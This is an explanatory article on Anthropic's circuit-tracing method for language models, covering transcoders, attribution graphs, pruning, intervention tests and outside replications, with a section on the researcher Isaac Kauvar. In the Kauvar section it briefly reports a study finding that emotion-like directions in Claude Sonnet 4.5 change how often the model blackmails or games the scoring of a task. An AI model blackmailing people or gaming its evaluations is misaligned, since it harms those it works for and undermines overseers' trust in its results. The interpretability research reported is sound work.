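# Isaac Kauvar and the circuit-tracing method for language models

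## What the paper set out to do, and Isaac Kauvar's part in the work

Circuit tracing is a method for finding the internal steps a language model took to reach a particular word on a particular prompt. A language model is a neural network that reads a piece of text, called the prompt, and scores every possible continuation. The company that runs the model can record every number the network computes along the way, but there are very many of these numbers and they are unlabeled. Circuit tracing turns them into a diagram, called an attribution graph, in which most nodes represent something a person can name and each arrow represents the effect of one node on another. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe how neural networks work in terms people can understand.

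A team of 27 people at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the circuit-tracing method on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small model that receives the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and continues with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph for this prompt has two main paths. One runs from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of sports in general, including football. The other runs from the name and raises the score for basketball while lowering the score for football. When the researchers suppressed the units for either "sport" or "Michael Jordan", the score for "basketball" changed a great deal and the other group of units changed much less, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

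### Inside a transformer

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer of the network reads from and adds to. Since the layers only add, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers added, which makes it easier to work out how much a single contribution mattered.

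Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head has an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much it draws from each earlier position. The MLP processes each position separately, multiplying the vector by a matrix, passing the results through nonlinear units called neurons, and adding a combination of their outputs back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each possible next token.

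In the basketball example, the final position holds only the word "of", so information about Michael Jordan has to reach it through attention heads. MLP layers along the way do much of the computation that links his name to basketball.

### Why single neurons make poor units

The obvious nodes for a diagram of a neural network are its neurons. Earlier researchers used them with some success in vision models, where they found circuits of neurons that seemed to represent visual concepts. In language models, however, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, where the model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

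Suppose a network must keep track of three concepts with only two numbers. It can assign them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart in the plane. The first number now changes whenever any of the three concepts is present, so it doesn't represent a single concept by itself. But the concepts can still be recovered by measuring how far a point lies along each direction and setting negative readings to zero. A point made by the first concept alone gives the readings 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identify the right concepts but at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore causes little error when few concepts are present at once, which is usually the case because any given concept, such as basketball, is absent from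 most text.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to do this unpacking on a large scale. Researchers train it on vectors recorded at one point in the model. It converts each recorded vector x into a much longer list of activations, a = ReLU(W_enc x + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then rebuilds the vector as W_dec a. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − W_dec a‖² plus a penalty on activity, so that only a few entries of a are above zero at a time. Each entry is called a feature and often matches a concept people can name. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

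The case against neurons has recently become less clear. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse as SAE features, and they built a circuit-tracing method directly on neurons. Sparse neurons may still be hard to interpret, because a neuron that is seldom active may respond to several unrelated things. Still, the result removes one reason for training a helper network first, and Ameisen and colleagues had themselves written that neurons could replace their learned features and give useful insights.

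### From a state to a computation

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in the model, but a circuit has to show how those features produced the features at a later point. An MLP layer, with its nonlinear neurons, usually lies between the two points.

The influence of one SAE feature on another across an MLP layer has no single value, and estimates of it vary with the method used. For example, a neuron might output its total input if the total is positive, and zero otherwise. If feature A adds 3 to the input and feature B subtracts 4, the neuron outputs zero. Removing A would not change the output, which suggests that A contributed nothing, but without B, A would have contributed 3. A's contribution depends on whatever else is active, and an MLP layer has many such neurons.

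A transcoder avoids this difficulty. It has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output, y, so the error term becomes ‖y − W_dec a‖². Each feature now does a small part of the layer's work by writing a certain direction to the output when a certain other direction is present in the input. The nonlinearity is in the feature's threshold, and researchers can replace the MLP layer with the whole set of features.

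Only addition, attention and a rescaling step called normalisation remain between one transcoder feature and the next. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the rescaling fixed at the values they had on the prompt, which makes the path linear. An earlier feature's effect on a later one is then its activation times a fixed weight. The weight measures how well what the earlier feature writes matches what the later one reads. If A and B send 3 and −4 to a later transcoder feature, the sum is −1 and the feature stays off, but each contribution still has a definite value that doesn't depend on the other.

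A transcoder may get the right output by the wrong method because it replaces a computation, whereas an SAE only has to reconstruct existing activations. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's own, which would give different outputs on unfamiliar text.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced circuit tracing through transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe the core logic of their own graphs as essentially the same. Their additions include the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They also added nodes to the graph for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct,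 changed how graphs are cut down to a readable size, and built an interactive viewer.

### The two papers of March 2025

Ameisen and colleagues set out to describe and check a method, and used a few case studies to illustrate it. They worked on an 18-layer research model trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Most of the worked examples use the 18-layer model. For addition, they switched to Haiku, where the patterns were clearer.

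Most of the findings about Haiku's behaviour are in a companion paper of the same date, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). It applied the method to topics such as planning, hallucination, refusals and the handling of several languages. Much of the public discussion of circuit tracing concerns these results, but most of the evidence on how far a graph can be trusted is in the methods paper.

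The authors acknowledged that their method falls short of the ideal, a circuit whose units and connections are interpretable and hold for every input, because an attribution graph holds for only one prompt. Anthropic's plain-language announcement, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, lists the work among several safety efforts, alongside real-time monitoring and the science of alignment, and calls such research one of the company's "highest-risk, highest-reward investments".

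### Isaac Kauvar

Isaac Kauvar, a neuroscientist at Anthropic, is not among the methods paper's 27 authors or in its acknowledgments, and the companion paper does not list him either. His published contributions begin with later work.

Kauvar studied optics and then worked in neuroscience before coming to circuit tracing. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Isaac Kauvar*, a profile from his time at Stanford University, he studied optics there as an engineering physics major and earned a PhD in electrical engineering under Karl Deisseroth and Gordon Wetzstein. For his dissertation, he built optical tools that record thousands of neurons across the brain of an awake mouse. Grosenick Lab's profile, *Isaac Kauvar, Ph.D*, credits him with co-leading the development of fiber photometry, a technique for recording the activity of chosen populations of neurons.

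This bears fairly directly on language models. In both cases the researcher has recordings from a very large number of units and must work out what their joint activity represents and how it produces behaviour. In a language model, though, the researcher can record every unit and alter any of them.

On his personal website, which still lists his Stanford post, Kauvar says he is interested in how networks of neurons produce intelligence and behaviour. As a postdoctoral fellow with Nick Haber, he worked on curiosity in animals and artificial agents. A 2024 paper with Haber and M. Hutson is the closest to his present field. It uses gradient-based interpretability to make learning agents less prone to distraction.

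By July 2025 Kauvar was publishing with Anthropic's interpretability team. He is third of eleven authors on *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 31 July 2025), which extended attribution graphs to explain attention patterns. He is also third of seven on *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 21 October 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Both papers mark their core research contributors, and he is not one of them. The October paper compares some of the model's features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Kauvar is a neuroscientist, but the paper does not attribute the comparison to any particular author.

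His role is larger in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published on 2 April 2026, where he is second of sixteen authors, after Sofroniew, and one of five core research contributors. The team found directions in the residual stream of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts such as "desperate" or "calm", and showed that they influence what the model does, including how often it blackmails or games the scoring of a task. The team stresses that this does not imply any subjective experience of emotion. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the essayist Nicole Rust compares this use of the word "emotion" to a laptop's "memory", which stores and retrieves without any experience of remembering. The team derived the emotion directions by averaging the model's activity over stories about each emotion, a simpler technique than circuit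 tracing. Kauvar also co-authored *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the team published in July 2026.

Kauvar seems to have given no public talk or interview about interpretability. Some of the method's authors have explained it in public, including Emmanuel Ameisen in Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* and Joshua Batson in an interview with Lawfare. The closest Kauvar has come to giving his own view is a short piece on how a persona changes an assistant's response, which he alone signed in the August 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes. The positions in the joint papers are the teams' and cannot be read as his personal views.

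Kauvar used the March 2025 method most directly in a note with Purvi Goel and Nicholas Turner, published in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The note is about features that look alike but act differently. On a prompt asking for the colour of grass, two active cross-layer transcoder features both seemed to represent green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

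To tell such features apart, the three authors looked at which later features each one feeds, using a measure from the methods paper called target-weighted expected residual attribution. For an earlier feature s and a later feature t it is

V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

where V is the fixed weight between the two, a_s and a_t are their activations, and E is an average over many texts. Pairs that are never active together score zero, however large the weight between them. By this measure the inert "green" feature turned out to feed features for hexadecimal colour codes, and inhibiting it did change the model's answer when the question was about the hex value of green.

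The authors then tested the idea on ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature would change the model's answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the rankings on a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.457 when Claude was given the passages that most activate each feature. Adding the downstream features improved it to 0.381, and also adding the output tokens each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. The sample is small and the gain is modest. The first score may be more striking, because reading these passages is the standard way to name a feature, and here it was barely better than chance at showing which feature mattered.

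## Building an attribution graph

To build an attribution graph, researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). This step takes the most compute, but they do it only once for each model. For each prompt, they then replace the MLP layers with the CLT, correct its errors, compute the edges and prune the graph to a readable size.

### Training the cross-layer transcoder

A CLT has a separate set of features at each layer of the model. Let x^ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ, at one token position. The activations of that layer's features are

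a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ),

where JumpReLU leaves a value alone if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each row of W_enc^ℓ is the encoder vector of one feature, the direction that the feature reads. A feature also has several decoder vectors, one for its own layer and one for each later layer. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from that layer and all the earlier ones:

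ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss compares the estimate with the MLP's real output y^ℓ at every layer:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖².

The sparsity penalty discourages activity:

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ).

Here ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating feature i's decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so strengthening an already strong feature barely raises the penalty, and the penalty roughly counts the active features. If the penalty left out the decoder length, training could lower it by shrinking the CLT's activations and lengthening its decoders, without switching any features off.

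Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Haiku's error was nearly twice as high even though its transcoder was larger and used more features per token, and this higher error matters for the companion paper's results.

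CLTs take a lot of compute to train because they have so many decoders. The first layer of the 18-layer model has no MLP, which leaves 17 layers to imitate. Per-layer transcoders need 17 decoder matrices for this, while a CLT needs 17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153. Ameisen and colleagues estimated how long CLTs for Google's open Gemma 2 models would take to train on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, running at half its peak speed. A CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on a billion tokens. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours on three billion tokens.

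Actual runs by outside groups have been smaller. In presenting the open-source training library *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100 hours. The recorded activations took up about 20 terabytes of storage before compression and 4 afterwards.

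### The replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with its MLP outputs replaced by the CLT's estimates. Its attention heads work as usual. Errors build up because a wrong output at one layer changes the input to the next, and the residual streams soon become unlike those the CLT was trained on.

The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, even with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts at random from a public dataset and kept only those where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy cases, such as completing a half-finished word, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

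The researchers therefore build a more exact copy, called the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values and add the CLT's error, e^ℓ = y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ, as a constant at every layer and token position. Each layer's output is then ŷ^ℓ + e^ℓ = y^ℓ, so every activation and logit matches the original exactly.

The match is exact by construction, whatever the quality of the CLT. If no CLT features were active, ŷ^ℓ would be zero, the error term would contain the whole MLP output, and the logits would still agree. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from that point. Researchers have to change an activation and compare how the two models respond to find out whether they work by the same steps.

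### Nodes and edges

The graph describes the local replacement model and has four kinds of node. Token nodes represent the starting vectors of the words in the prompt. Feature nodes each represent a feature at one position where it is active. Error nodes represent the constants e^ℓ. Output nodes represent candidate next tokens. The method's open-source library, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), includes the ten most likely candidates, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability.

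An edge from a source s to a later feature t has the weight

a_s × w_(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of the source. To get w_(s→t), start from the decoder vectors of s and follow every route to the encoder vector of t that runs through the residual stream and attention heads but not through another feature. Then add up what arrives. For a cross-layer feature, the sum includes each layer it writes to before t reads. Nobody has to list the routes one by one, since a single backward pass through the model from t gives the weights from all earlier nodes at once. The cost of a graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features.

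Because all the routes are linear, a feature's total input, before its threshold, equals the sum of its incoming edges. In an invented graph with one token, one error node, two features (A and B) and one logit, feature A receives 2 from the token and 2 from the error node, so its total input is 4. Feature B receives 4 from the token. The logit receives 3 from A and −1 from B, so its total input is 2.

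### Pruning

Around a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output along all direct and indirect paths.

It first takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total coming into the same node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. In the invented graph, A supplies 0.75 of the logit's input and B supplies 0.25. The token and the error node each supply half of A's input, and the token supplies all of B's. If N is the matrix of these shares, then N² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, N³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

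N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The influence on the logit is then 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. For the token it is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and for the error node 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. When a graph has several output nodes, the algorithm weights them by their probabilities.

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, in descending order, as long as their combined share of the total influence stays within a chosen threshold. The four influences above add up to 2, and A, the token and the error node account for 87.5% of that, so a threshold of 0.9 removes only B. The pruned graph then includes A's contribution of 3 to the logit but not B's contribution of −1. Influence measures the size of a node's effect regardless of its sign, so pruning can easily remove a weak inhibitory path.

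By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes with about 80% of the influence, then the edges with about 98% of what remains. They call these thresholds arbitrary. This pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, depending on the prompt's length. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) used the same settings on a 14-turn conversation, with features that describe whole turns instead of single tokens. Pruning cut that graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. That is still too many to read, and Der and colleagues picked out the final diagram by hand.

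Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features and how much of error:

- The replacement score is the share of influence that goes back to the prompt's tokens and not to error nodes. In the invented graph it is 0.625.
- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over the nodes with more weight for influential ones. With a weight of 1 for the logit, the invented graph scores (1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) / 2, or about 0.81.

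The completeness score gives partial credit, since error entering a node counts against only that node. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that traces back to the prompt.

Pruned nodes count as error in both scores. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations that published joint replications in August 2025, do this by adding a removed node's output to the error node at the same layer and position. Removing B from the invented graph thus lowers the replacement score from 0.625 to 0.375. Ameisen and colleagues give the following figures for one real prompt, about an "International Advanced Security Group":

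| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 55 nodes is small enough to study, but about 30% of the weighted input to its nodes comes from errors or removed nodes.

Scores from different tools are not always comparable. On Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate a graph, only features that the user has grouped count toward either score, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). The same graph can therefore score lower there because its user has grouped few features.

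### Reading the acronym graph

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their graphs with an example about a made-up organisation. The 18-layer model receives "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". Because "DAG" is a single token, the graph has to connect three words to one output.

Even after pruning, many nodes do nearly the same thing. For example, three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features feed the same later nodes. The researchers merge such features by hand into a supernode, looking for features that promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. The "say D_" supernode, which promotes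 an acronym with D in the first open place, contains six features, while "say _A" contains one.

The simplified graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs from features for the word, through features that promote its first letter in the right position, to a "say DAG" feature and then the output. The path from "Analytics" passes through "say _A" and "say DA_" features in layer 13 or later. Each word also has a direct edge to the output, which represents information that attention heads carry without going through other features. Other features represent that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym already has its N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The authors suspect that it acts by changing where the model attends, which is held fixed in the graph.

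This account of the model is easy to follow, but it depends on two kinds of human judgement. The first is naming the features. Ameisen and colleagues could check their feature names in a study of addition by plotting each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes in names they had based on example passages. For instance, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

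The second is the choice of what to draw. The authors did not score their simplified diagrams, because these often leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a maths problem". A completeness score of 0.70 therefore applies to the pruned graph behind a diagram, and the diagram itself accounts for less.

### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

The same procedure works with per-layer transcoders, which need less compute for a given number of features. Ameisen and colleagues justify the extra compute for CLTs mainly by their simpler graphs. On a prompt with an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features. On another prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", the replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

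These figures most likely describe single example graphs rather than averages over many prompts, since the paper lists each figure beside a link to one graph. The paper plots the averages over a set of 260 prompts, and they support the same conclusion. The authors report that changing from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other choice of method.

Paths are shorter with a CLT because it merges repeated steps. In many transformers the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a piece of information fades relative to the rest unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time this happens. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their graph contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them all with features in layer 1, each of which writes to many layers.

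Shorter paths probably also explain much of the difference in replacement scores. On the "Examiner interviews" prompt, the completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders. Suppose errors supply 20% of the input to every node. A path of two steps then keeps 0.8², or 64%, of the influence, and a path of four steps keeps 0.8⁴, or 41%. Two graphs can therefore have the same completeness score but very different replacement scores.

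However, the merging can hide interactions between features. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph is simpler but omits this interaction, so it is less faithful if the original model really works that way.

In the joint replications of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found a smaller advantage for CLTs. They compared transcoders with roughly equal numbers of parameters on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and ran a similar comparison on Llama-3.2-1B. CLTs generally scored higher on both, but per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". The group also trained one type of per-layer transcoder further to match GPT-2's predictions. This brought the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's (a measure of the difference fell from 0.33 to 0.20),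 but its graphs scored slightly worse (the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705).

For larger open models, the choice often depends on what is available. The PyPI page for a version of the *circuit-tracer* library lists CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-1B and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, but only per-layer transcoders for the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families. Both kinds of transcoder easily outperformed plain neurons in Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, but Arora and colleagues have since repeated one of the companion paper's case studies with neurons and obtained similar results.

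## Testing a graph: the authors' interventions and outside evaluations

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which matches the original model by construction but may not work by the same steps. Suppose a graph contains a chain from feature A through feature B to the word "basketball". If the original model works the same way, weakening A in it should weaken B and lower the score for "basketball". Ameisen and colleagues test such predictions by changing features inside the original model. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two models respond.

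### Constrained patching

A CLT feature writes to many layers, which makes it hard to change by the right amount. The obvious method is to run the model and add the feature's output at each layer. This can count the feature's effect twice, because the original model may already compute the later outputs from the earlier ones. In an invented example, layer 2 of a model writes 2 units of "Texas", and layer 3 converts any "Texas" it receives into the same amount of "Austin". A CLT could represent both steps as one feature that writes 2 units of "Texas" to layer 2 and 2 units of "Austin" to layer 3. If a researcher adds both outputs during a run, layer 3 converts the added "Texas" into 2 units of "Austin", the researcher adds 2 more, and the total is 4.

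Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the activations of the CLT's features.
2. Choose a feature, a multiplier M and a range of layers. The feature's activation a will become M × a, so M = 0 removes the feature and M = −1 reverses it.
3. At each layer in the range, take the recorded MLP output and add (M − 1) × a times the feature's decoder vector for that layer.
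4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values and let the model compute the later layers as usual, with the attention patterns frozen.
5. Compare the later features and the logits with those of the first run.

In the Texas example, layer 3's recorded output contains no "Austin", so adding the feature's output gives exactly 2 units.

The range can't cover every layer, because the patch would then hold all the MLP outputs constant and leave nothing to test. Where it ends affects the result. In the acronym graph, "Analytics" acts mainly through features in layer 13 and later. A patch that ends before layer 13 lets those features respond, while one that continues to the last layers holds many of them constant and has less effect on "DAG".

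Iterative patching, an alternative to constrained patching, recomputes the features inside the range after each change. It includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but it calculates them with the CLT, and errors build up with each step. Ameisen and colleagues consider it less suitable for testing a graph. Hanna and colleagues' open-source library offers both methods and uses iterative patching by default.

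Some edges are nearly certain to pass the test. With the attention patterns frozen, A acts directly on B through the same fixed weights that determine the graph's edges, so suppressing A should change B as expected. If the patch ends at the layer where B reads its input, this change is certain. The test is more informative about whether the change in B then affects feature C and the output as expected, because the original model's own MLPs have to carry the effect there. In the acronym example, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" features further along the path, as the graph suggested.

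### The sum 36 + 59

The most detailed case study in the methods paper is an addition problem. Haiku receives "calc: 36+59=" and answers 95. In the graph, features for the last digits, "_6" and "_9", feed a lookup feature active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature promotes sums that end in 5. Separately, features for the rough size of the two numbers promote sums around 92, which combined with the final 5 gives 95.

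The lookup step, which recognises particular combinations of numbers, is necessary because a feature adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Its total inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 would together equal its total inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, because the same four numbers contribute in both cases. If the feature is active for both correct pairs, it must therefore also be active for at least one of the wrong pairs.

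To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed one group of features at a time. Suppressing "_6" weakened the whole ones-digit path and left the magnitude path mostly intact. Suppressing the features for rough size had the opposite effect. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate.

The answers themselves are harder to interpret. The new ones digits probably have no simple explanation, since reversing a feature puts the model into a state that ordinary text may never produce. With "_6" suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had lost the 6, added 9 to itself and kept the 8 from 18. Suppressing "_9" should then give 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Both answers keep the 9 in the tens place, which fits the separate magnitude path. Other patches made the answer less precise. Suppressing the lookup feature, for example, spread Haiku's predictions over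 a range of about 5.

### How well influence predicts effects

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests without hand-picked groups. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn, with constrained patches over three layers, and measured how much each later feature changed. The Spearman correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the measured change was 0.72. This statistic compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Influence also predicted the change in the model's output better than direct edges or activations did.

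A correlation of 0.72 is fairly high, but it has two weaknesses as evidence of faithfulness. Both quantities ignore sign, so a pair of features can count as agreeing even if one excites the other in the graph but inhibits it in the original model. The average also seems to include direct edges, which are almost certain to agree, so the correlation for knock-on effects alone is probably lower.

In another test, the authors made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model and followed its effects through the later layers. One layer on, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity would have the same error (2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4). Averages for the largest CLT, at different layers and for different kinds of change, were between about 0.6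 and 0.8.

Further on, the discrepancies compounded, with the direction of the effect becoming gradually less accurate and its size sometimes completely wrong. The authors suspect this happens because the local replacement model doesn't recompute normalisation. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine scores. Larger CLTs reconstruct the model's activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a more faithful graph.

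The interventions in the case studies succeeded more than these results would suggest, perhaps partly because Ameisen and colleagues ran them in ways that made it easier to confirm a graph. They usually changed a whole supernode and checked only whether other groups and the output moved in the right direction. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero did too little. In the acronym example, reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect, and a clear effect required multiplying it by −5. They also tried several layer ranges for each patch and used the one with the largest effect. They disclose all of this and call their validation "very coarse".

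### The open-source tools

Researchers outside Anthropic can run the same kinds of test on open models with the *circuit-tracer* library. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors, according to Anthropic's release note, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web version. Lindsey and colleagues report that people had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by August 2025.

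Hanna and colleagues used the library on Gemma 2 2B to repeat a result from the companion paper. For the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model's top answer was "Austin", at 44%. The graph contained a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin. The researchers found matching California features with a prompt about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values, using a constrained patch over layers 16 to 21. "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%.

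So the intermediate step affects the answer in a second model too. But this is not independent confirmation, because Ameisen and Lindsey co-wrote the library paper and the patch used the same kind of oversized steering. Lindsey and colleagues add that Gemma's graph also has shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas.

### Replications by other groups

The most useful outside replication examined a task whose mechanism researchers already knew much about. In 2023, Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire studied the same task with a CLT in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. They trained the CLT with about 590,000 features,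 wrote their own code to build the graph, and plotted how strongly each influential feature promoted every possible end year for every start year.

The match was partial. The CLT found features that promote larger numbers, without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study. But some of the most influential ones barely depended on the start year. One of them promoted 62 even when the war had begun in 1790. Others were very narrow, including one that contributed only when the start year was 11. A feature that ranked 14th of 137 favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons".

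Goodfire concludes that CLTs find relevant structure but give a less clean picture than the earlier study. It chose its features from a single prompt and suggests that combining several prompts might remove some of the distracting features. The comparison is also based on what each feature adds to the logits and involves no patching. It therefore shows that the CLT's features resemble the known neurons, but not that they affect each other as the graph indicates.

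Other groups have replicated the training. Draye and colleagues report CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, in line with earlier CLTs. A graph can score well on both measures and still be unfaithful. Draye and colleagues also write that applications of CLTs remain limited, and they name two studies, one by Goodfire and an analysis of multilingual models.

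### Shortcuts and lost structure

A more serious criticism is that CLT graphs are short because they merge steps. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph contained an interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features that the CLT graph omitted. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the CLT unfaithful, but they don't establish whether the original model has the interaction.

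Georg Lange and colleagues argue that this is a systematic problem. Their paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, listed at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, starts from a tiny network whose mechanism they set by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Four neurons in the first layer each detect one way a pair can differ, for example with ReLU(a − b − 1). A second-layer neuron adds their outputs, subtracts 1, and is active only if both pairs differ.

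A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed the network's outputs perfectly but used no features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table that produced the final answer directly from the inputs. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data did learn the second step.

The sparsity penalty helps explain this. It depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors when they are concatenated into one vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features of length 1 have a total of 4. The tanh function further reduces the penalty on long decoders. Once a feature is active, having it write to later layers too adds little to the penalty, so the CLT can lower its total penalty by skipping intermediate features.

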